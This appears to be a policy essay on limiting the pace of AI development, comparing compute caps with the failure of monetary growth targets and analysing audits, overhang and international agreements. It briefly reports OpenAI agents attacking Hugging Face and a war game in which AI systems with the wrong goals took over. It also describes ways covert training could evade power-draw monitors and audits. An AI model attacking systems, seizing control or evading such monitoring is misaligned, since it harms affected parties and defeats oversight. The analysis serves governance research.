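The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies rename or rearrange their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that use little compute. The simplest robust definition would count everything a company does, but they propose a narrower one so that companies can spend compute on safety research and serve the public. They would remove some of the narrower definition's exclusions if auditors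 found them too hard to judge.

The AI Futures Project tried to avoid that judgement in its August proposal by making companies publish their safety research, which removes the reward for passing off capabilities work as safety. This rule is also easier to audit. Auditors know far less about a project than the company does, so they would often have to guess the project's purpose, but they can easily check whether the company has published its code and results.

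The forecasters consider another approach competitive, in which auditors would check that the work was safety research, estimate how much it could improve the company's models and adjust the required share accordingly. VCAD is closer to this approach. Its public summaries show competitors how much research a company does without revealing the results, so they do not create the same disincentive. Lifland considers publishing the summaries desirable but less essential than having an auditor verify them.

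### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for in September, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. METR has had this level of access to Anthropic's systems. Under the AI Futures Project's proposals, such auditors would check that compute reported as serving customers really did so, and that the company didn't train on the results. They could look into a suspicious job and talk to the people who started it, which an auditor with only the published totals could not do. The project's forecasters think that embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough for rules within the US, and that whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

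The amount of material to check is a serious obstacle. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR had to use AI to read most of it and was not sure it could trust the answers (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). The analysis cost about $400,000 in AI credits, and METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. This was a single investigation, while VCAD would need checks of a whole company's computing every two weeks.

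According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI paid for the credits. An investigator who depends on the company for money and computing power is in a weak position if the company becomes less cooperative. California lawmakers have passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could help show who is qualified, but evaluators would still need their own budget and a guaranteed right of access.

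### Why large training runs are hard to hide

The main reply to these worries is that the biggest training runs need an enormous amount of hardware. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 117,000 of them running at full speed for 100 days. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough of it. Inspectors could look for large data centres and ask their owners to account for the chips.

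Some of the tools needed for enforcement already exist. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will require foreign cloud companies to install software that verifies the identity and location of its chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, but Nvidia has not announced penalties for companies that refuse.

An inspector might also be able to tell from outside what a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that a GPU drew while it was idle, training a model or running one. He fitted a statistical monitor to the permitted activities, idling and running a model, so that it would flag anything else. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised the training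 in five different ways. When he alternated training with permitted work to hide it, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Kimpson also found a version of baseline inflation. If the operator secretly trained a model during the initial recording, the monitor could treat training as normal and miss it later.

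Methods for verifying AI workloads are not yet ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

Even good detection of large runs would miss much of what drives progress. A cluster of 760 H100s would take about 42 years at full speed to perform 10^27 FLOP, so it could not realistically breach a ceiling at that level. But in a month it could complete about 200 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, none of which would stand out the way a frontier training run does. Many might involve running models instead of training them, which Kimpson's monitor would treat as permitted. *There is no need for mutually trusted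 chips*, a LessWrong post on verification between hostile countries, argues that even accurate figures for total training compute, or for the split between training and running models, would not rule out covert development. Inspectors would need evidence about individual jobs.

The temptation to cheat also grows as better chips and methods accumulate while a limit is in place. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* predicts that a forbidden model will become cheaper to build and a larger advance over the permitted ones. A ceiling on large training runs is the easiest rule to enforce today, but it leaves most research untouched. A government that also wants to slow research will need job-by-job records under either design, and the ceiling's remaining advantage is that it needs no baseline or history.

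## What does the failure of monetary growth rules teach?

Central banks have more experience than anyone else in limiting how fast a measured quantity may grow. By the mid-1970s many rich countries had suffered high inflation and rapid, erratic growth in the money supply. According to Argy, Brennan and Stevens, people widely accepted that inflation could not come down unless money growth slowed. West Germany began publishing a money growth target in late 1974. The United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, and Britain, France and Italy soon after. By the late 1980s the American and British authorities had largely stopped using their targets to guide policy.

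### Friedman's rule

The American economist Milton Friedman had argued since 1959 for a strict version, in which the central bank would announce one growth rate for the money supply and keep to it every year. In 1967 he suggested 3 to 5 percent a year for currency plus commercial bank deposits. He thought the exact rate mattered less than keeping it steady and publicly known.

Friedman's reason for controlling money instead of prices resembles the case for limiting compute. He agreed that prices were more important, but a central bank affects prices slowly and indirectly, so a bank that steered by them would tend to act too late and then too strongly. It could control the quantity of money far more directly, much as a regulator can count training compute before a model exists.

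The rule depends on an identity:

M × V = P × Q

M is the quantity of money, P is the price level and Q is the real output of the economy. V is velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for some of that output. The identity is always true, because economists calculate velocity by dividing the value of output by the quantity of money. Pakko, in *The 1985 Humphrey-Hawkins Testimony*, also gives the approximate version for growth rates:

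m + v = p + q

Suppose the economy can grow by 3 percent a year and velocity rises by 1 percent. Money growth of 4 percent then raises total spending by 5 percent, which leaves about 2 percent for inflation. If velocity falls by 3 percent instead, the same money growth raises spending by only 1 percent. Either prices fall or output grows more slowly than it could, and in practice the result is often a recession. A constant rate of money growth therefore keeps inflation steady only if velocity is stable or changes at a rate the central bank can predict.

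### The American targets, 1979 to 1982

In October 1979 Paul Volcker, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, persuaded his colleagues to focus on money growth and let interest rates swing much more widely. The main target was M1, which is cash plus the deposits people can spend directly. The Fed also set a target for M2, a broader measure that includes savings deposits. *Managing a New Policy Framework* (Kliesen and Wheelock, 2020) lists the results.

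| Fourth quarter to fourth quarter | M1 target | M1 growth | M2 target | M2 growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 to 1980 | 4.0 to 6.5% | 7.3% | 6 to 9% | 9.6% |
| 1980 to 1981 | 3.5 to 6.0% | 2.3% | 6 to 9% | 9.5% |
| 1981 to 1982 | 2.5 to 5.5% | 8.5% | 6 to 9% | 9.2% |

M1 missed its range in all three years. In 1981 it grew too slowly while M2 grew too fast, so policy was too tight by M1 and too loose by M2. Volcker increasingly preferred M2. Lawrence Roos, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and the most committed monetarist at the Fed's policy meetings, defended M1 because his economists found it easier to control and more closely related to spending.

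New kinds of bank account were part of the trouble. From the end of 1980, banks throughout the country could offer NOW accounts, which paid interest and let customers write cheques. People moved savings into them, which raised M1 even though they did not plan to spend more. Congressional Research Service (1982) describes how the Fed split M1 into two versions and adjusted its targets to separate real changes in spendable money from transfers between accounts. The adjustment reduced the 1981 growth figure from 5.0 percent to the 2.3 percent shown in the table.

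In 1979 another new type of account had distorted the figures in the opposite direction by drawing money out of M1 as the Fed then defined it. The Fed expected this to take 3 percentage points off M1 growth and lowered its target range to match. Later that year it halved the correction because customers were switching to the new accounts more slowly than it had forecast.

Velocity then fell unusually sharply in 1982. Broaddus and Goodfriend, in *Base Drift and the Longer Run Growth of M1*, suggest that the Fed's own policy was partly responsible. The sudden slowdown in money growth in 1981 had brought inflation down, and lower inflation reduced interest rates. People then gave up less interest by keeping money in a low-interest account, so they held more of it for each dollar they spent. Keeping M1 within its range would have squeezed an economy already in a deep recession. In October 1982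 the Fed decided to give M1 much less weight than usual and went back to paying more attention to interest rates. It still announced yearly ranges for M1, but it described the 1983 range as one for monitoring only. Roos asked for a study first, but Volcker replied that nobody could know how M1 would behave in the short run.

Inflation had meanwhile fallen from 14.6 percent in the spring of 1980 to 2.4 percent by July 1983. The country went through two recessions in that time, though rising oil prices and a short period of credit controls also contributed to them. Hakes and Rose report in *The 1979–1982 Monetary Policy Experiment* that many monetarists have since denied that this was a test of their theory. Roos complained at the time that the Fed had set sensible targets and failed to hit them. Broaddus and Goodfriend think that if money growth had slowed gradually, as announced, velocity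 might have fallen more gradually too. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a strictly followed rule would have done, but better evidence that officials will not follow one once the link between money and spending seems to have broken.

Little harm followed when the Fed stopped enforcing its money growth targets. M1 again rose far above its target range in 1985, and according to *The Fed's Money Supply Ranges* (Stern, 1986), the Fed chose to ignore the overshoot while inflation stayed low.

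### How each miss became the next baseline

The Fed set each year's M1 target as a percentage increase on the level M1 had actually reached, even if that level was off target. Misses therefore carried over into later targets, which economists call base drift. A speed limit on AI progress would drift in the same way if its base were reset each year to the level actually reached.

In Broaddus and Goodfriend's adjusted figures, for example, M1 was $424.1 billion at the end of 1981. The midpoint of the Fed's 1982 range was 4 percent growth, which would have brought M1 to about $441 billion, but it reached $462.3 billion. The Fed started its 1983 range from there, about $21 billion higher than if it had started from the midpoint. The first 1983 range was 4 to 8 percent, so its midpoint implied about $490 billion by the end of the year. M1 passed that level in the second quarter, and the Fed set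 a new range starting from the higher level.

By the end of 1984, M1 was $57 billion (12 percent) higher than it would have been if the Fed had hit the midpoint every year since 1975. Base drift accounted for about a quarter of M1's growth in those nine years. The estimate is hypothetical, because the Fed might have chosen different targets if it had kept hitting them. Random misses would have partly cancelled out, but M1 finished above its range in 1977, 1978, 1980 and 1982, and below it only in 1981. Broaddus and Goodfriend argue that the procedure itself weakened discipline, because the Fed knew that the next target would not require it to reverse any miss.

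They proposed counting each year's growth from the midpoint of the previous year's range, which amounts to a fixed path. They also wanted to replace the range of growth rates, which forms a wedge when measured from a single starting point, with a band of constant width around the path. The wedge allows almost no error in January and a lot in December. The band would allow the same error all year and give the Fed time to correct an earlier miss gradually. An AI regulator that used a fixed path with noisy measurements could also set a band of constant width.

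Walsh's *In Defense of Base Drift* (1986) shows that the best amount of base drift depends on how much of the disturbance to velocity and income is permanent. If people permanently want to hold more money, forcing the money supply back to its old path would lower prices needlessly. Broaddus and Goodfriend accept that the Fed should move the path when it has conclusive evidence of a permanent change, but oppose moving it automatically every year.

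For AI, the same reasoning supports a tighter limit. A better training method raises the capability developers get from each unit of compute, and the gain is usually permanent because developers don't forget the method. A regulator who adjusted a compute path for permanent changes would therefore lower it. A rolling base instead raises the path automatically whenever a developer overshoots.

### The British targets

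Britain's Labour government had published money targets from 1976, but Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives, elected in 1979, made them central to a strategy lasting several years. They raised the Bank of England's main lending rate from 12 to 17 percent during 1979. In March 1980 they announced falling target ranges for growth in sterling M3 (£M3), a broad measure of money covering cash and sterling bank deposits. The range for 1980/81 was 7 to 11 percent, according to *The origins of the Budget in 1980*, and was meant to fall to 4 to 8 percent by 1983/84.

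£M3 overshot its target within months. One cause was the end of the "corset", a scheme that had penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1981), the Treasury minister Nigel Lawson admitted that removing it had revealed distortions in the recorded figures. Under the corset, some lending had moved outside the banks, where £M3 did not count it. That lending came back when the scheme ended, so the rise in £M3 included old activity as well as new growth. AI regulators could face a similar problem if developers moved research to uncounted chips during a limit and brought it back afterwards.

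The government cut interest rates by one percentage point in July 1980 and by two more in November, although £M3 was still above its range. Hotson (2010), who was a junior economist at the Bank at the time, recalls in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that ministers accepted that policy had been tight enough. In the March 1981 Budget, the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, set a new range of 6 to 10 percent and measured it from the actual level of £M3 that February (Hansard 1981), so the overshoot became part of the new base, as it had in the United States.

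£M3 was a doubtful choice from the start. Two of Hotson's colleagues had reported in 1977 that they could not find a simple equation to explain how much broad money people held. *The 1981 Budget* argues that the government picked the wrong measure, because the relationship between narrow money and income had survived the 1970s and the one between £M3 and inflation had not. Howe preferred £M3 because it was closely linked to public spending and borrowing, and Hotson describes the targets as a device for restraining the government's own spending departments. But the American experience suggests that a measure with a better record could also have failed, since M1 had looked dependable there until 1982.

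Officials also struggled to say whether they were on target. Hotson remembers that revisions to the seasonal adjustments tended to push £M3 outside its range. In 1982 the government replaced the single target with one range covering three measures of money, as Fforde (1982) explained in *Setting monetary objectives*. By the 1987 Budget, according to Hansard (1987), short-term interest rates were the "essential instrument". The government kept a target of 2 to 6 percent for M0, a very narrow measure of money, but that year it turned to keeping the pound in line with the German mark.

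### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy, had anticipated the problem. In a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His remark concerns a relationship between two quantities, so it is narrower than what people now often mean by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The Bank could still count £M3 correctly after 1980, but it could no longer infer anything reliable about inflation from the count.

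Goodhart's own team experienced this. Hotson, who was on the team, helped build a new model of money, which deregulation disrupted in the early 1980s. A banking reform ten years earlier had upset previous equations in much the same way, and Hotson admits that the economists had a "touching faith" in better statistical techniques.

A relationship can also change because a policy succeeds. *Reflections on Monetary History* points out that central banks that keep inflation steady have to offset every change in velocity with an opposite change in money. The link between money and income seen in earlier data then changes, even if nobody tries to evade the policy.

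AI researchers already know Goodhart's law as a warning about metrics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's wording and examines what goes wrong when people or machines optimise too hard for a measure. A rule on training compute would be vulnerable to the law in its original form. Researchers worked out the relationship between compute and capability while developers were free to scale up, and a cap would give developers a reason to look for other ways to increase capability.

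### A target as a guide

The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, is the usual counterexample. It often missed its money targets, but for more than two decades it used them to guide its decisions and had to explain itself when it departed from them. It was also independent of the government and already trusted to fight inflation, so the targets may explain only part of its record. The British targets had less to support them because ministers still controlled interest rates. A published path for AI progress could similarly oblige companies and regulators to explain every overshoot, even if it did not prevent any. But such a path works best when the institution that publishes it also wants the outcome it is meant to produce, and a company racing its rivals may not.

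Friedman himself later had doubts. Mises Institute's *Friedman changes his mind* quotes him telling the Financial Times that using the quantity of money as a target "has not been a success", and that he would no longer push it so hard. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman 2003), he still called velocity "ordinarily very stable", but showed that it had climbed to nearly 20 percent above its trend by 1997 and then fallen back by 2003. He praised the Fed for holding money growth to 3.2 percent a year during the rise and letting it reach 7.5 percent during the fall, which is the kind of discretion his rule was meant to remove. A constant rate between the two would have allowed too much spending in the first period and too little in the second.

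### What carries over to AI

The identities for effective compute and money have the same form. In each, the result officials care about equals a quantity they can count multiplied by how intensively people use it.

| Money | AI |
|---|---|
| Quantity of money | Training compute |
| Velocity | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Total spending | Effective compute |
| NOW accounts and other new deposits | New training methods |
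| Base drift | Overshoots forgiven on a rolling base |

The unpredictable term is a much bigger problem for an AI speed limit than for a money rule. The rise in velocity that Friedman described added about 2.6 percentage points a year to spending growth, roughly two-thirds of a 4 percent money rule. Epoch AI's estimate of software progress could be wrong by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year in either direction, which is three and a half times a limit of 0.2 OOM. Errors in a money rule may also cancel over time because velocity can fall as well as rise, whereas algorithmic efficiency almost always rises, at an uncertain rate.

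New training methods such as reinforcement learning distort a compute count much as NOW accounts distorted M1. The Fed had an easier task in some ways, because it knew from the law when banks could start offering the new accounts and could see how much money was in them. Its forecast for 1979 was still wrong by half. A developer can keep a new method secret, so an AI regulator might learn of it only after the models had improved.

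Training compute, total research compute and perplexity could easily give conflicting readings of whether a company was speeding up, as M1 and M2 did for monetary growth. If the rule does not specify in advance which measure prevails, each company will favour the one that makes it look slowest.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A central bank wants a stable outcome, so it fails if spending grows too slowly or too fast. A limit on AI is meant to gain time, and even an imperfect limit gains some. Suppose a dangerous level is 3.4 OOM of effective compute away. At today's pace of about 1.7 OOM a year, developers would reach it in two years. If a rule held growth in training compute to 0.2 OOM a year while software progress continued at 1 OOM a year, effective compute would grow by 1.2 OOM a year, six times the rate expected by a regulator who had ignored software. The rule would have failed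 badly by the standards of monetary policy, but it would still delay the dangerous level by about ten months. Whether that delay justifies the rule's drawbacks depends on how well people use the extra time.

Central banks also had a better alternative to money supply targets. When the Fed lost confidence in M1, it could still set interest rates and watch monthly consumer price figures. Overseers of AI have no equally reliable index of danger, so they might have to keep using a flawed measure of compute for longer than the Fed used M1.

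The most serious difference is that a central bank can reverse its mistakes in both directions. The Fed can drain money by selling securities, and it can add money when it has been too strict, as it did in 1982. An AI regulator can loosen a limit that is too tight, but it cannot make researchers forget a method, and it may be unable to recover every copy of a model that has spread. If developers overshoot, a fixed path can only make them wait until the schedule catches up. Base drift is therefore a more serious fault in a speed limit on AI than it was in the Fed's targets, because regulators cannot remove the excess later.

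## What builds up under a ceiling, and what happens when it is lifted?

A ceiling stops developers from training more capable models, but the technology behind those models keeps improving. This creates overhang, the gain that developers could make quickly if the ceiling were lifted. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute. Effective compute is often a better unit because it also accounts for improvements in training methods.

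### Where the overhang comes from

Chips are the easiest buildup to see. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, and that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept growing at that pace through a four-year ceiling, manufacturers would be selling 39 times as much computing power per quarter by the end. Companies would buy most of it to serve customers, but they could switch it to training once the rule allowed. Organizations other than the leading developers also use much of the existing computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

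Better algorithms can also accumulate under a capability ceiling, because researchers find many of them in small experiments. A company could save a new method until it was allowed to use it in a large run.

The money available for a larger model is harder to estimate. The cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. A company that can't train a larger model will spend its money on something else, but investors could offer more as soon as a larger model became legal, especially if they expected a big jump in capability.

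Developers could also store data. The AI Futures Project warns that if a pause allowed companies only to run existing models, they might use those models to generate training data and save it for when training resumed.

### A four-year ceiling in numbers

Let h be the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, a the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and r the permitted growth in effective compute, all in OOM a year. If a developer's training budget stays the same, the overhang after T years is

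overhang = (h + a − r) × T

Suppose hardware performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year (h = 0.15) and algorithms improve threefold (a = 0.48). Each dollar then buys 4.2 times as much effective compute as it did the year before. After a four-year ceiling on effective compute, the old budget would buy a model with about 310 times (4.2^4) the effective compute of the last one allowed. That is 2.5 OOM, or about a year and a half of progress at today's pace.

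Under a speed limit of 0.2 OOM a year, effective compute would grow 6.3-fold over the four years, leaving an overhang of about 49-fold, or 1.7 OOM. The table also includes a ceiling on training compute alone, which would let developers use better algorithms as soon as they find them.

| Rule in force for four years | Rise in effective compute under the rule | Further rise the old budget buys afterwards | Cost of the largest legal model at the end, as a share of the old budget |
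|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on effective compute | None | 311-fold | 0.3% |
| Speed limit of 0.2 OOM a year on effective compute | 6.3-fold | 49-fold | 2% |
| Ceiling on training compute | 81-fold | 3.8-fold | 26% |

In each row, multiplying the rise under the rule by the rise afterwards gives about 311. A ceiling on training compute creates little overhang because it holds back little progress.

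The ceiling example leaves out several things that would make the overhang larger. If budgets also grew 3.5-fold a year, the old figure of 311-fold would become about 47,000-fold. On a constant budget, Epoch AI's latest figure for hardware and its best guess for software progress would give an overhang of about 49,000-fold, although the bottom of its software range would give only about 80-fold. Stored data would add to the overhang.

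Other omissions make the figure too high. The example assumes that research continues at full speed for four years, that the chips are available on the first day, and that a team can use 310 times the effective compute well without having trained any models in between.

The speed-limit example has the same gaps and one of its own. To stay within the limit, a developer would have to cut its spending on each new flagship model by about 62 percent a year. Other things would very likely change if the largest legal model cost 2 percent of what it had four years earlier. The example also ignores what developers would learn from the steadily larger models the limit allowed, which would help them use the remaining overhang.

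### Does progress catch up or resume at the old rate?

*Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple cases. In one, a developer that pauses for a year resumes at its old rate and stays a year behind where it would have been. In the other, it soon catches up, and the pause has no lasting effect on its progress. The post's author expects the truth to lie somewhere in between but does not know where. The answer depends, for example, on how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute would have been.

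Gan works out an intermediate case, in which compute keeps growing during a pause and capability depends on how much research capacity a developer has used in total. To put numbers on it, suppose that research capacity doubles every year, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes. That paper has compute doubling every six months, but a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. A milestone that was due t₀ years after the start of a pause lasting D years then arrives after

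t = log₂(2^t₀ + 2^D − 1) years

A one-year pause delays every milestone, but it delays later ones less. A milestone due immediately arrives 12 months late, one due after a year arrives 7 months late, one due after two years arrives 4 months late, and one due after four years arrives only a month late.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues that preparation is most useful in a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study the problem but not yet dangerous. A six-month pause well before the window delays it without making it longer. After the pause, the overhang speeds up progress, which makes up part of the delay. If this faster progress happens inside the window, developers pass through it more quickly than they would have without a pause. The effect is worse after a longer pause, and it fades if the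 window is far enough away for the overhang to run out first. Calero therefore wants a slowdown to begin before the window and last through it.

A pause followed by faster catch-up can lower total risk, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. The pause itself adds months of exposure, as Gan points out, but if compute keeps growing, developers afterwards spend less time at each of the more dangerous levels. In his calibration, a pause lowers total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. This result assumes that the risk of moving to a stronger model rises only in proportion to speed. If going twice as fast more than doubles that risk, for instance because testers miss more, even an early pause could raise total risk.

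There may be no good historical test of any of this. *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that a close analogue exists, since that would require a technology with a steadily growing input like training compute that some outside event suddenly halted. The end of Britain's "corset" on bank deposits is at best a partial analogue. The lending that returned to the banks had continued elsewhere during the restriction, so its return is better evidence of evasion than of catch-up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the World Wide Web spread quickly once it appeared because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. Nobody had banned the web, so this example shows only that a new use can spread quickly when the equipment is in place.

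### Why a growing overhang is harder to contain

An overhang can also end a restriction early because, as Calero warns, the temptation to cheat grows with the overhang. In the worked example, a model that cost $1 billion when the ceiling began would cost about $3.2 million four years later, so many more companies and countries could afford to go beyond the ceiling. A developer who spent $1 billion would get 310 times the permitted effective compute. The temptation is smaller but still considerable under the speed limit, where the largest legal model would cost about $20 million and $1 billion would buy 49 times the permitted level.

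Calero sees two options if the overhang gets too large. A government can let capabilities grow faster, or it can restrict the chips and research that add to the overhang. He expects the second option to have serious drawbacks, because it would mean stopping companies from building chip factories or telling academics what they may study.

A ceiling could also end without anyone cheating, and *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways. The law might expire without renewal, or developers might meet a condition that ends it. A government might repeal it after a rival country made a sudden advance, or a court might strike it down. The overhang would not matter if the rule were permanent and nobody could evade it. Because a ceiling can end, a government that imposes one needs to plan for what replaces it.

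### What slows the build-up

All these estimates assume that chips and algorithms improve as fast under a restriction as they would without one. Calero thinks this is reasonable for a six-month pause but not for a five-year cap on research compute. Chip makers improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production, so if slower AI progress reduced demand for chips, hardware would improve more slowly and the overhang would grow less each year. He also notes that AI companies are already short of compute. If they used every chip that training no longer needed to serve customers, few would sit idle, but a company could still move them back to training later. Calero says it is hard to be confident about any of this.

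*Cruxes for overhang* adds that AI progress speeds itself up in ways a ceiling would interrupt. Better models help with research, bring in revenue, attract investors and help companies keep their researchers. Large training runs also teach people how to do larger ones. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the team had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. After a long ceiling, developers therefore lack some of the knowledge they would need for a sudden jump, because nobody has had the chance to acquire it or the people who had it have left.

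The evidence on algorithms is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and counts how many of them researchers could have developed under caps of different sizes. It concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though very strict ones might. But the count weights minor and major improvements equally. Calero argues that some of the most important ideas work only at scale. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, would not have worked well in a model the size of GPT-2, however much compute researchers used to look for it.

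Physical limits would also spread out any jump. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI argues that these delays get longer as projects grow, and that uncertain returns discourage investors from paying for a huge expansion all at once. However, the delays limit a company's total stock of compute more than the size of one run. In the same analysis, Epoch AI expects that developers can keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving more of their existing chips to training. After a ceiling is lifted, the first part of the jump could therefore come quickly, and the rest would have to wait for construction.

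Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, gave a different reason not to worry too much about early restrictions. During what he called the "ramp-up", companies make training runs larger mainly by spending more. Once the leading company is spending as much as it is willing to, runs can grow only about as fast as computing gets cheaper. If AI that transforms the world arrives during the ramp-up, companies will have plenty of room for a sudden increase in spending whether or not governments restricted them earlier, so a restriction would mostly delay AI and make little difference to how fast the last stage goes. The overhang is a serious objection only if such AI arrives after the ramp-up, when unrestricted companies would already have used up that room.

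The ramp-up doesn't seem to be over. Training compute is growing fivefold a year and training costs are growing 3.5-fold, so higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. But the room for further increases shrinks every year, which weakens Gloor's argument. He also assumed that rules on training compute would not stop algorithms from improving, which was one of his reasons for starting early. Nobody could hold AI at a critical stage indefinitely if algorithms kept improving.

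### Can a gradual release get rid of the overhang?

*Cruxes for overhang* recommends raising a ceiling gradually instead of letting it expire. This avoids the jump, and developers gain experience at each size before they move to the next. But this shrinks the overhang only if r is larger than h + a in the formula above, which means the regulator has to let effective compute grow faster than the technology is improving.

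In the worked example, h + a is 0.62 OOM a year. If the regulator let effective compute grow by 1 OOM a year after the four-year ceiling, the 2.5 OOM overhang would take about six and a half years to disappear. If it allowed only 0.2 OOM a year, the overhang would keep growing by 0.42 OOM a year, and the longer the regulator waited to lift the rule, the larger the jump would be. The gradual release works only while the rule stays in force.

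Calero suggests one other way the overhang could end. Progress may slow naturally as developers run out of good ideas or training runs approach physical limits, such as the time signals take to travel between chips. If a slowly rising cap lasted until then, the overhang would disappear on its own. Nobody knows when that would happen, so a government can't count on it.

### When an agreement collapses

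The hardest case is an international agreement that lasts for years and then fails. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the US and China to prevent an intelligence explosion while continuing to build data centres. The forecasters call the unused computing power "dry tinder", because companies could use it to race very fast if the deal collapsed. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay, the forecasters put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years at about 48 percent.

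Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how fast the race would be, with compute growing about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a weaker effect, with each tenfold increase making it 3.2 times faster.

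| Growth in compute before the collapse | Time for a year's explosion, if tenfold compute gives 5 times the speed | Time if tenfold compute gives 3.2 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (2033) | 15 days | 37 days |
| 10,000-fold (2040) | 14 hours | 3.7 days |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a similar figure in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, saying that a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take about a month in 2033. The shortest estimates are probably unrealistic. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that if researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't shorten the wait.

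The forecasters' remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. Chips installed after the deal would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the other could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. The aim is to return both countries to roughly the amount of compute they had before the deal.

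Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, and in 2040 the explosion could be over by then. The violator might defend its data centres or copy its models elsewhere before losing them. Most seriously, the other country might not go through with it. If the US broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, the US would destroy China's in return, so fear of retaliation would protect the violator. Factories and robots could quickly replace the lost chips, so the two countries would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and with them most of the physical economy.

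Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high, so that countries carry out the threat only to prevent something worse. If China chose not to destroy the data centres, that would suggest it did not find the American project very frightening. He admits that governments might misjudge the danger, and this is the failure he worries about most. His group has run about ten war games that begin with a deal like Plan A, and roughly two ended badly after the limits were lifted. In one, governments had cut the compute for AI development without monitoring how companies used the rest. Safety research made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits, and AI systems with the wrong goals took over. War games reflect what the players believe, so they are better for finding ways a deal could fail than for estimating how often it would.

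Forethought's alternative is to limit the construction of chips and data centres and let software advance slowly. If that deal collapsed, developers would still have to build the extra data centres before they could race at full speed. Governments could also switch to building more compute later, whereas it would be hard to persuade them to destroy existing data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable plan but prefers his own, because a country can destroy chips but cannot undo the discovery of an algorithm. He also thinks extra compute would make safety easier, since companies could use methods that are less efficient but easier to monitor. Forethought is unsure which plan is safer, and leans towards limiting chips first.

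## How would each design change the gap between leaders and followers?

Companies and countries will judge a restraint partly by where it leaves them relative to their rivals. A ceiling lets followers catch up, while a speed limit may or may not, depending on the starting point used to measure each developer's growth.

Suppose the leader's largest model took 10^27 FLOP to train and a follower's took 10^26, a gap of one order of magnitude (OOM). If both grow by 0.7 OOM a year, as frontier training runs do now, the follower stays ten times smaller and about 17 months behind (1/0.7 years). Now suppose that a common limit holds the leader back while the follower keeps growing at its old speed. The follower draws level after

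T = g / (u − r)

where g is the starting gap, u is the follower's unrestrained growth and r is the growth that the limit permits.

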